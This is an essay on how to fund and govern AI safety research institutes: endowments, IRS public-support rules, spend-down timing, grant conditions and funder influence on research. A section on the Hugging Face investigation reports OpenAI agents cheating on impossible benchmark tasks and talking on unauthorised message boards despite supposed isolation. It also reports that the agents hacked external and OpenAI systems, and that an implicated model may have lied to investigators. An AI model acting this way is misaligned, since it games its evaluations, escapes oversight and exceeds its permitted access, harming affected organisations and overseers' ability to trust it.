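University staff found the institute careless and uncooperative. Its people travelled without risk assessments and used the wrong email system. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom, the director, for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In its final report, the institute admitted that it had not invested enough in university politics, according to Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper. Wallsten notes that some accounts also mention controversies about Bostrom.

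The quarrels arose from a disagreement about what counted as good work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals that other scholars cite, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This disagreement became more awkward as the institute outgrew the faculty that housed it and hired many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty existed to teach philosophy and had little to gain from managing the institute, however famous it was.

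Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor, could not rescue it. At the institute's request, Open Philanthropy asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, but former staff say the request was poorly received. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

One closure doesn't show that universities are bad hosts in general. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has worked inside a university since 2019 and remains productive, though Wallsten considers it vulnerable for the same reason and too dependent on a single donor. A university also provides students, colleagues and a respected name from the start. A donor who wants these advantages should settle the terms of a separation before giving the money, because a university that rejects them then is unlikely to be generous later. The agreement should say who approves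 hiring and how quickly, and whether the institute can leave with its name, data and unspent grants.

### An endowed institute away from capitals

Wallsten is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, though he makes his proposal in his own name. He designed his strategy institute to avoid the failures of earlier bodies, including the one at Oxford. It would be a freestanding organisation with its own board and a $250 million endowment that the donors could never take back. Donors would have no board seats and no veto. Trustees would serve staggered terms, so that nobody could replace them all at once, and would have to follow public rules on conflicts of interest.

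He would also put the institute far from Washington and Brussels, because researchers who live near politicians tend to want their approval. His main precedent is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which scientists from Los Alamos founded in 1984. It has a small resident faculty and many affiliates who keep their jobs elsewhere. Companies pay to hear its ideas, but its rules prevent them from directing the research. It has survived for four decades, which is good evidence that the legal form works, though Santa Fe generally avoids policy questions.

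This design would have removed Oxford's power over the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so no faculty could have frozen its hiring or refused a grant. But it would not have made Bostrom a better manager, and an independent institute has to run its own payroll, visas and accounts. FHI, which had forgotten to cancel SIM cards, would have needed a strong operations team more than independence.

It would also remove the pressure that changed OpenAI, but only because strategy research is cheap enough to fund without investors. The same endowment would barely cover a year at the 200-person laboratory costed earlier. Wallsten's form suits the research he wants, but an institute that trains models would need a far larger gift to adopt it.

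Distance from capitals is less convincing as a protection. According to one account that Wallsten cites, RAND declined because of its federal funding, staff who moved in and out of government, and weaker ties to universities, even though it was founded in Santa Monica, California. Distance might reduce social pressure on researchers, but it also makes learning what officials need harder, though a few regular trips to Washington would cost little.

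The weakest part of the plan is how the institute would start. Wallsten expects two or three frontier AI companies and one or two foundations to pay for the first board, director and scholars. The institute would then spend about two years showing donors its early work while it raised the endowment, and he thinks the AI companies are the best source. Meanwhile, it would be asking for $250 million from the companies whose safety promises it was supposed to judge. He acknowledges that founders have the most influence at the start, when they choose the people and rules that outlast them. It would be safer to raise the first money from foundations alone, or to have the companies pay the whole endowment into a trust before anyone hires a director.

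If the companies gave their own shares, the trustees should sell them quickly. Otherwise a report criticizing one of the companies could reduce the value of the institute's endowment.

Even an irrevocable gift may leave the donor with some influence. Wallsten praises the $280 million trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta paid the money in two parts, in 2019 and 2022, and the trust is spending it down. Until the second payment, the board's members had a reason to care what Meta thought of them. An endowment whose returns cover the institution's costs avoids this problem.

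It creates another problem, because trustees who don't need to raise money can continue the work after it has stopped being useful. Wallsten wants outside reviewers with no stake in the institute's survival, and says the design should be revised or abandoned if the research has not informed any decision after five years. But trustees rarely vote to close their own institution, and his rules give donors no way to make them. The founding deed could instead require a court or an independent panel to decide whether to close the institute, and name the charity that would receive its money. That would give outsiders some power over the institute without giving any to the companies.

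### The US public-support test

American founders also have to consider how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will classify their charity. A charity that gets most of its money from one source may count as a private foundation, with the payout rules and limits described earlier. Other foundations also have to supervise grants to private foundations more closely. Universities don't face this test, because the law treats them as public charities whoever funds them.

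Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), a charity passes the main test if at least one-third of its support over five years comes from the public, governments or other public charities. Gifts from any one private donor count as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support. A married couple counts as one donor. Government grants and gifts from most publicly supported charities count in full.

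Suppose an institute receives $200 million over five years. A wealthy individual gives $160 million and the US government gives $40 million.

| Source | Amount | Amount that counts as public |
|---|---|---|
| Individual donor | $160 million | $4 million (2% of $200 million) |
| Government | $40 million | $40 million |
| **Total** | **$200 million** | **$44 million, or 22%** |

The institute's public share falls short of one-third. To reach one-third while keeping the large gift, the institute would need about $73 million from the government instead of $40 million. If it had only large private donors, it would need 17 unrelated ones, since each could add at most two percentage points to the public share and 16 would bring it to only 32%.

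An institute with a 22% public share can still qualify, because the IRS accepts a share of 10% or more if other facts show that the organisation is publicly supported. The IRS considers whether the charity keeps trying to raise money from the public, whether its board represents broad public interests and whether it provides services directly to the public. An institute has a reasonable case if it publishes its research and has an independent board, but not if its main donor has filled the board with friends. If the other $40 million came from a second wealthy individual, the public share would be only 4% and the institute would fail both tests.

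New charities have time to find more donors. The IRS treats a charity that qualifies at the start as a public charity for its first five tax years, whatever share of its support comes from the public. An institute founded in 2026 would therefore first have to pass the public support test in 2031. It should calculate its share every year before then, because finding a dozen new donors in the final year would be difficult.

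The IRS also lets a charity leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation. In the example, leaving out the $160 million would raise the public share to 100%. But the grant has to be unexpectedly large, come from a disinterested person, and be made in response to the charity's existing public support. A founding gift would rarely qualify, because the charity has no public support yet.

The IRS counts a government grant for research that benefits the public towards an institute's public share, but it treats a payment that mainly serves the agency's own needs as income from services. Income from testing models under contract for a ministry therefore adds nothing to the public share under this test. A second test, summarised in the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, does count income from charitable services, but it allows no more than a third of support to come from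 investments and unrelated business.

That limit would exclude an institute funded by its endowment, and the main test would also be hard to meet. If Wallsten's institute received all of its $12 million a year from interest and dividends, it would need another $6 million a year in public support to reach one-third, or about $1.3 million to reach 10%. It could instead accept private status as an operating foundation, which does its own research rather than mainly making grants. Its donors would get the same deductions as donors to a public charity, and it would pay about $170,000 a year in tax on $12 million of investment income.

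Private foundation status would be much less suitable for an alignment institute that uses commercial models. A private foundation generally may not buy goods or services from its major donors, even at a fair price. If OpenAI or Anthropic became a major donor, the institute could use that company's models free of charge, but it could no longer pay for them.

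## Setting the terms of payment

An institution with a good charter still needs money to pay its staff. The funder and the institution therefore also have to agree on how long the money should last, when it arrives, which conditions apply, and who gets what is left if the institution closes.

### Endowment or spend-down

An institution with an endowment invests its capital and lives on the returns, so it can continue indefinitely. In a spend-down, it uses up the capital as well by a fixed date. If *E* is the capital and *r* is the yearly return after inflation, a permanent endowment gives

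*rE* a year,

and spending everything over *T* years gives

*rE* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ) a year.

At 4%, $1 billion provides $40 million a year indefinitely, or about $149 million a year for eight years. The permanent budget would not quite cover the 60-person alignment institute costed earlier, while the eight-year budget would cover three such institutes.

A fall in the markets can disrupt either plan. If the capital lost 30% of its value just after the start, the eight-year budget would drop to $104 million, and there would be little time to recover. An institution on a short spend-down should therefore keep the next few years' money in safe bonds, even if they earn less than 4%. If researchers' pay rose 4% a year faster than other prices, a permanent endowment would pay for about a third fewer researchers after ten years.

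Some plans fall between the two. Wallsten wants to draw $12 million a year, or 4.8%, from a $250 million endowment. At a 4% return, the endowment would run out after about 46 years, which matters little for research that he expects to take a decade or more.

### How timelines change the choice

Research on making transformative AI safe may lose most of its value once such a system exists. Suppose each year carries a 15% chance that later research comes too late. Research done eight years from now would then have about a 27% chance (0.85⁸) of still mattering. A dollar saved for one year at a 4% return grows to $1.04 but has only an 85% chance of being useful, so it is worth about 88 cents. Saving it makes sense only if the institution could use each dollar at least 13% more effectively next year.

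The table applies this to the $1 billion, with payments at the end of each year. The last two columns give the average amount the institution would spend before it was too late.

| Plan | Yearly budget | Spent in time, 15% risk a year | Spent in time, 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $275 million | $746 million | $1,048 million |
| 8 years | $149 million | $612 million | $1,086 million |
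| 15 years | $90 million | $465 million | $1,152 million |
| Permanent | $40 million | $227 million | $1,960 million |

When the annual risk of being too late is lower than the return, a longer plan does better. At a 15% risk, the shortest plan comes out best in the table only because every dollar is counted as equally useful. Few institutions could spend $275 million a year well from the start, so eight years may still be better than four. A 15% risk is also pessimistic, since it implies an even chance of being too late within a little over four years.

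More detailed models have produced very different results. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and divides it between research and influence over AI's development. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the funder did best by spending 25–35% of the capital a year. If it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, the best rate was roughly 5–15%. These plans were generally only 5–15% better than spending just the returns on the capital, so a funder who gets the rate somewhat wrong may not lose much.

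In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) wanted to give equal amounts each year until the "singularity", after which he thinks his money will no longer matter. If the singularity were equally likely to come in five years or ten, he would spread half his money over five years and half over ten, giving 15% of the starting sum in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years and a more realistic spread of dates, he would start at about 20% and then give less.

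The rate in an older model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI comes early, but its author says the model isn't correct. A funder shouldn't rely on any of these rates. Dickens's advice to recalculate before each donation is more useful, because we learn more each year about how close transformative AI is.

### Should donors wait?

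The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks large donors should hold on to most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself, a period he calls the intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* summarises his argument that investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers could do jobs for which nobody can now hire enough people. He also denies that money will be useless after AGI.

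Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports that MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor give perhaps 5% of their budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, would give 30–50% in that time. It argues that most future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as anyone else's. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's funding, but if she waited for it to grow to $10 billion, she might supply only 1% of a trillion dollars.

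This reply is too simple because it assumes that a donor's impact depends on her share of all giving. If a good project needs $50 million, it doesn't matter how much other donors are spending elsewhere. But Manifund is right that organisations take time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the same reason for funding more now, before the expected wave of new money. MacAskill himself worries that his argument might fail if giving well depends on lessons people can learn only by trying things in the real world.

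The sensible compromise for a research institution is to pay for people early and keep some of the money for computing later, because a team needs years to learn to work together, while the institution can buy tokens within days. This fits the distinction in Ord's (2014) *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* between work that is more valuable early, such as setting a direction and building up a field, and work that is better done once the problem is clearer.

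How long funding lasts also depends on large donors' spending plans. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, Cari Tuna said that she and Dustin Moskovitz "approach a spend-down rate", so an institute that depends on their money should not count on it lasting for ever.

### Keeping a reserve

Even a funder who expects transformative AI soon should keep some money in reserve. The forecast may be wrong, and an institution that has spent everything by 2030 can't help in 2035. Better projects may also appear, particularly if AI becomes good at research. In Cook and Corlouer's model, funders who got clear warning that AGI was near, and could spend a tenth of their money in the last six months, did 36% better than funders who got no warning. Cook later conceded that this part of the model was "subtly problematic" and that he had not recalculated the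 results, so the figure gives only rough support for keeping a reserve.

Other donors may also withdraw. The reserve needed for this is the yearly cost, times the share of it that could disappear, times the number of years it would take to find a replacement. If a funder who pays half of a $44 million budget leaves and the institute needs 18 months to replace the money, it needs

$44 million × 0.5 × 1.5 = $33 million.

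A donor who keeps the reserve in her own account can change her mind about how to use it, so the institution is safer if it holds the money itself under written spending rules. Forethought raises a similar idea for donors who want to save but fear that their values will drift. They could irrevocably give their money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution.

### One payment or several

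A single payment gives the institution the most security and the funder the least control. It suits a small endowment or a team with a long record. Most funders of a new institution will prefer to pay in instalments, so that they can stop if the institution hires badly or its founders fall out.

Staff may start looking for other jobs before each renewal. The funder can reduce this risk by deciding early. If it decides each January whether to pay for the year after next, the institution always has at least a year's notice. A final payment to cover an orderly closure also helps.

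Funders often make their payments depend on each other. This helps at the start, because no funder wants to pay for an institute that is only half funded, but it is dangerous later. Suppose a donor and a state each have an independent 10% chance of withdrawing. If each pays only while the other does, the institution has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of losing both sources of funding, compared with 1% if they pay separately. They should therefore drop the condition once both have made their first payment.

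### Which conditions help?

The best conditions concern things the research needs anyway. Part of Resolution's grant, for example, depends on staff and computing. Such conditions keep the funder from paying for unfilled positions or unused chips.

These conditions still need careful wording, because a year-end target for staff numbers rewards a director for hiring weak candidates to meet it. Funders would do better to release money as each senior researcher signs a contract, with enough to pay for that person's team for several years. The institution must also control its own hiring, which the Future of Humanity Institute didn't. To get more computing power, the institution could show that it has used most of its current allowance and explain what it would do with more.

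A security condition is reasonable for any institution that handles unreleased models, since the companies that own those models will want the same protection. But the funder has to pay for the secure system before sending anyone to inspect it.

Making payment depend on a fixed result works badly for exploratory research. If a funder promises $20 million for a proof that a training method is safe, the researchers could choose a definition of "safe" that makes the proof easy, and they would have a reason to play down any obstacle they found. Resolution could also lose money for discovering that alignment is harder than expected, which everyone needs to know.

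Requiring a funder's approval before publication is worse, especially if the funder is an AI company or a ministry. Even if the funder never refuses, researchers may avoid subjects they expect it to dislike.

Restrictions on what the money can buy do less harm, but their effects add up. If an institute has $40 million and must spend $30 million of it on chips, it can't use that $30 million to hire another mathematician, even when it has more chips than it needs. A funder can usually protect its purpose by limiting the money to the institution's stated mission and prohibiting a few uses, such as training a frontier model.

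### Evidence on long and flexible grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop one, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work that followed.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested whether freer funding produces more research of this kind. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large non-profit, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI usually funds a person for five years, renews most appointments at least once and lets its investigators change direction. It is lenient at the first review and gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. A typical NIH grant funds a defined project for three to five years,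 and reviewers are less forgiving of failure at renewal.

The comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied largely on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues removed people with no good match in the other group, which left 69 HHMI investigators and 348 prizewinners. They then gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI investigators, and compared how each group's output changed.

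HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and about 97% more papers among the most-cited 1%. They also had 35% more failures, meaning papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier paper. This suggests that they took more risks, as HHMI wanted.

HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, so its judges may have been good at spotting people about to do something new. The investigators also had more money, and per dollar they did not publish more papers than NIH-funded scientists. The two groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years. If the risk of being too late is 15% a year, research done after five years has a 44% chance of still mattering, so a funder with short timelines can expect less benefit from this kind of freedom.

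Other evidence casts doubt on the value of length alone. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at major American research universities and offered each a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's design by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. On average, researchers would give up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year.

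The respondents were answering a hypothetical question and could apply for other grants. Still, the two studies are compatible, because HHMI offered a package that included freedom, expert feedback and a gentle first review, while Myers and Tham varied only money and time. An institution with seven years of funding that employs its researchers on one-year contracts will probably get little of the benefit. Myers and Tham also found that researchers were more likely to expand existing projects with larger grants and to try something unrelated with smaller ones. A large institute could therefore set aside some money for small projects that don't need the research director's approval.

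### Limiting one funder's share

Wallsten argues that relying on one funder is dangerous even if its intentions are good, because the institution fails if that funder leaves. Capping each funder's share is the obvious remedy, but most new institutions would not meet the cap at launch. Resolution would not have met it either, though it plans to seek other funders once it has shown results.

A cap on any one funder's share of the budget can start loose and tighten. An agreement might allow one funder to supply everything in the first two years, two-thirds by the fourth and half by the sixth. The tightening is meant to make the director look for new donors while there is still time. The cap should not force the institution to refuse money when another funder withdraws, because the remaining funder's share then rises automatically.

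### If the institution closes

An American charity that closes must pay its debts and then use what is left for charitable purposes, usually by giving it to another charity or a government. A government often reserves the right to reclaim unspent money or equipment it paid for. When a donor and a government share the cost, they should agree in advance who owns what, because a legal dispute may use up the remaining money.

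Chips lose value fast, so any decision about them has to be quick. Chips worth $10 million that lost a third of their value each year would be worth about $3 million after three years. The agreement can name a university or public institute to take them. Rented computing is easier to give up if the contract allows early cancellation, but the closing budget has to cover any penalty.

The agreement should also name a secure institution to receive any unreleased models and research that could help someone do harm, or require the staff to delete them.

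### A $300 million example

Suppose a donor and a state each promise $150 million to the 60-person alignment institute. The institute spends $30 million in its first year while it hires, then $44 million a year, plus $10 million a year for computing in years 3 to 5. These figures leave out interest and inflation.

| Year | Donor, general | Donor, extra computing | State | Planned spending | Left at end of year |
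|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 25 | 30 | 65 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 44 | 66 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 54 | 57 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 54 | 48 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 54 | 39 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 44 | 20 |
| **Total** | **120** | **30** | **150** | **280** | |

The donor pays early because a private person can do so more easily than a ministry. The institute can spend her general funding on anything that serves its mission. She releases the money for computing when an outside reviewer agrees that the institute needs it. From the second year, the state's payments depend on a security inspection and proper accounts, and they fall in proportion if the institute has hired fewer people than planned. If one funder stops paying, the other cannot use that as a reason to stop.

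The last $20 million is for closing the institute. It would cover about ten months of staff costs, or less if the institute also had to pay to end computing contracts early.

If the state withdrew after its first payment, the institute could keep working at full size, without the extra computing, for about 20 months before spending any of the closing money. If the donor withdrew after hers, it could do so for about 33 months. Either period should be long enough to look for another funder.

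The schedule also lets the board adjust spending if its expectations about timelines change. If transformative AI seems further away at the end of the fourth year, the board could halve the general budget to $22 million and give up the extra computing. The institute would then last four more years instead of two, but it would lose about half its researchers.

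## Protecting the research from its funders and judging the results

A funder can bias an institution's research without telling anyone what to conclude. Researchers have good reason to keep happy the people who pay them and the people who give them access to the models they study.

### Influence without orders

Donors probably influence research most through their choice of topics, and this influence is hard to see from outside. If a donor pays for research on monitoring AI agents but not on whether companies should stop building them, the institution will learn a lot about monitoring and little about whether to stop. Even if every paper is honest, readers won't notice the questions that went unstudied for lack of money.

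The hope of having a grant renewed affects how researchers describe their results. A director whose grant runs out next year has a reason to call a failed experiment promising. Many donors in this field expect AI to be dangerous, so an institute that found little danger might worry about its next grant, which can push its research towards alarm. A funder's influence over hiring can outlast the grant, because a research director whom the funder recommended will tend to choose staff who share the director's views.

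AI companies can influence an institution without giving it any money. They decide which outsiders may study their models, how much access those outsiders get, and which details reports must leave out. They can also affect how research groups work with each other. Resolution would like to share its research tools with smaller organisations, but it doesn't know whether it could do so under the security measures it needs for access to the best models.

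METR has tightened its rules in response to such pressures. Its head, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it accepted donations from AI company employees, except senior decision-makers. It now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. It has never taken money from the companies themselves, but it does accept large numbers of free tokens from them.

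### Evidence from medicine

The best measurements of funder influence come from drug research, because thousands of clinical trials have similar designs and most have a disclosed funder. Researchers group similar trials by funder and compare how often the results in each group favour the product.

In 2012 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies of this kind. Industry-funded trials were 1.32 times as likely as independent trials to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of 100 independent trials were positive, about 66 of 100 sponsored trials would be. Cochrane's 2017 update drew on 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports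 that it agreed with the earlier reviews.

The sponsored trials in the 2012 review did not have a higher risk of bias in their methods. Their better results may have come from researchers drawing conclusions their data did not support. Companies may also pay to test drugs they already expect to work, which would produce favourable results without dishonesty.

Even partial independence from industry funding is associated with fewer results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92.1%) and in 85 of 106 trials funded jointly by industry and others (80.1%). These were highly cited trials, which may differ from ordinary ones. Of eleven earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found a link between industry funding and favourable results,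 and six did not.

### What applies to AI research

A safety test that an AI company pays for is the closest parallel to a sponsored drug trial, because the company sells the product and a good result helps sell it. If the medical pattern holds, a reviewer who checks only the methods may miss the problem. She should also compare the summary with the data and ask whether a more hostile author would have written the same conclusion.

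A mathematical proof is harder for a funder to distort, because any competent mathematician can check it, regardless of who paid for it. The funder might still influence which theorem researchers try to prove and how realistic its assumptions are. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about industry's effect on basic science than on clinical trials, though it calls the existing evidence "not reassuring".

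Company money is common in academic AI research. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla published a survey of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The survey did not test whether the money changed their findings. Such a test would be difficult because AI papers rarely share a standard design or a clear positive outcome. There is also no reason to assume that the figure of 1.32 applies to a philanthropic foundation, which has beliefs about AI but, unlike a drug company, does not have a product to sell.

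### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 breach shows how much influence a company can have without paying. The investigators were unusually open about this influence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and METR's edition of the report adds that Greenblatt, from Redwood, was contracting with METR.

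Donors therefore paid for most of the expertise. Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood funded work on AI control and on models that only pretend to be aligned, according to The Next Web. METR's supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED.

OpenAI gave the investigators free credits to use its models. They spent about $400,000 worth in six days, about 1% of Redwood's $36 million grant, so donors could have covered it. But donors could not have bought everything OpenAI provided. It raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the security filters that had blocked some of their analysis.

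OpenAI also decided what they could investigate. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had asked for one of them, which was whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question suited OpenAI, but it was fair because the benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

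The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would help. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that a full investigation should cover causes and countermeasures, and says this could take weeks or months. The agreement also covered a narrow period, which ended on 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the period ended.

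OpenAI first gave the investigators two days at its offices and about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied about 1,300 transcripts. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read so much text. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

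The 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer report described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joining the attack. OpenAI would not have accepted this report if it had wanted a whitewash.

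But OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the investigation. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' private reasoning, and the investigators changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except what the text points out.

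The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had paid them nothing, but they still felt pressure because they needed their access renewed.

As Platformer pointed out, no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted a law giving outsiders the same access after serious incidents as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

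He is right about the law, though the terms were much better than METR's earliest ones. *Clarifying METR’s auditing role* explains that METR first worked with AI companies under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

Refusing payment also creates a problem, because investigators can then do only as much work as donors will support. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as in more established industries. But an evaluator who depends on fees may fear losing the client. Frontier labs could reduce both problems by all paying into a common fund and letting an independent body choose who examines which company.

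### Scrutiny paid for with AI shares

The Next Web warned that a crash would shrink the budget for examining AI, calling this scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Suppose the 60-person alignment institute gets 60% of its $44 million annual budget from donors who give away a fixed percentage of their AI shares. If those shares halve in value, the institute loses $13.2 million a year, or 30% of its budget.

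If the institute discovered a flaw serious enough to frighten AI investors, both it and its donors would lose money. Gifts from AI companies wouldn't help, since they depend on the same businesses. METR avoids part of the problem by refusing money from frontier lab employees, but this rules out one of the largest new sources of donations.

Alexander Berger defends philanthropy partly on the grounds that governments move slowly. He also told Smith that "you don't necessarily want" the companies "regulating themselves". He thinks philanthropy is the right source of money for causes that have a strong ethical case but lack both majority support among voters and paying customers.

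This is a good argument for letting donors start the work. It doesn't show that they should still be paying for most of it in ten years, when governments will have had time to act. Coefficient's reliance on a Facebook fortune gives it some independence from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Facebook's parent company, Meta, competes with both. It will be less independent if Anthropic's shareholders become major donors.

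### The democratic objection

Some critics think rich people should not have this much influence, however good their intentions. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, debated the question with Berger in July 2026. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he describes big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He regards this as a use of power that citizens should examine before they feel grateful.

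Reich gives the example of Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising, then deciding to try the curriculum in the United States. Reich says he also has ideas about schools when he exercises, but he doesn't have Gates's money. He also asks why the public should subsidise such projects through tax deductions when donors face so little accountability.

Berger replies that a large gift is much like a small one, because both express a person's idea of a better world, and people in a free society shouldn't need public approval for that. He adds that elections neglect many of the people a donor can help. Children in poor countries who need a malaria vaccine can't vote in America, and people who would move to a city if it built more housing can't vote there yet. AI risk raises the same problem, since an accident could harm people in countries with no say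 over the companies or governments involved.

Reich accepts a more limited role for donors. He thinks they can pay for long, risky experiments that markets and elected governments avoid, then ask the public to adopt whatever works. A minister may be reluctant to spend $100 million on proofs that will probably fail, because opponents will call it waste, but a foundation can lose that sum and try again.

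On this view, a donor-funded institute has a strong claim to work on alignment theory, but a much weaker claim to decide whether a company may release a model. Reich thinks the danger grows as donors try to change public policy. Donors could therefore pay for testing models, but a public authority should make any binding decision based on the results.

Asterisk receives money from Coefficient, which it disclosed at the end of the discussion. It let Reich criticise large donors at length, so a grant doesn't have to silence critics. But it is awkward that one side of a debate about philanthropic power helps fund the host.

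Public money has more democratic legitimacy, but a government may also want to promote its own AI companies or use their products in its army. It can narrow the subjects an institute studies after an election, as happened to the American testing institute in 2025. It can also classify results, which keeps voters from holding ministers to account for them. Reich argues that citizens should repair their governments instead of handing the work to donors, without claiming that existing governments behave well.

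### Safeguards and their limits

An institution can refuse an unreasonable demand more easily if it has several funders, provided they are independent of each other. In Stanford PACS's interview, Cari Tuna says Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and her husband. If ten of those donors funded an institute through Coefficient, one organisation would still be judging its work.

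Every agreement with a funder or an AI company should include a right to publish. The company could have 30 days to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but no power over conclusions. The researchers should be free to say what kind of information the company removed and whether the removal matters, as the Hugging Face investigators did. The agreement can't stop the company from refusing to work with them again.

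Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. Epoch AI's *Support us* names each donor who has given this research group $70,000 or more, including Coefficient, which gave $22.7 million in October 2026. But readers also need to know what the funder did. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and found that only 20 of the 95 that declared industry funding explained the sponsor's role. An AI institute should also say who chose the question, supplied the data and saw the draft.

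Some secrecy will remain. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to METR's funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to unreleased models. Even full disclosure would not remove a conflict of interest, though it would warn readers about it.

Outside scientific reviewers can catch conclusions that go beyond the evidence, provided they see the data. But alignment has few experts, and many share a funder with the institution they are reviewing or hope to work there. A statistician or mathematician from another field may know less about AI, but she can still tell whether a conclusion follows from the data, and she has less to lose by objecting.

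Guaranteed model access is the hardest protection to obtain. An institution can sign contracts with two or more labs that set the length of access, the amount of use and a notice period. A lab could honor such a contract and still delay its answers or withhold its newest model. A law could compel access, but only in the country that passed it, and it would give the state influence over who counts as a qualified researcher. Models that anyone can download are a useful fallback for research that doesn't need the most capable systems.

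### Why success is hard to measure

An institute that works to prevent a catastrophe can't show that it prevented one. Suppose it cut the annual risk from 2% to 1%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. The chance of getting through five years safely would rise from 90% (0.98⁵) to 95% (0.99⁵). A funder who started with even odds that the institute was achieving this would be only 51% confident after five years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe wouldn't prove that the institute had failed either, since it might have come sooner without the research.

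Test scores offer something easier to count, but they lose their meaning as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a model's score on a benchmark as

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / *B*,

where *B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions still distinguish between the best models. If *B* falls by half, the variance of the noise term quadruples. Validity falls when the questions become too easy or leak into training data. For example, models passed human performance on the language test SuperGLUE within eighteen months of its release. A score target that a funder sets at the start will probably mean little by the fifth year.

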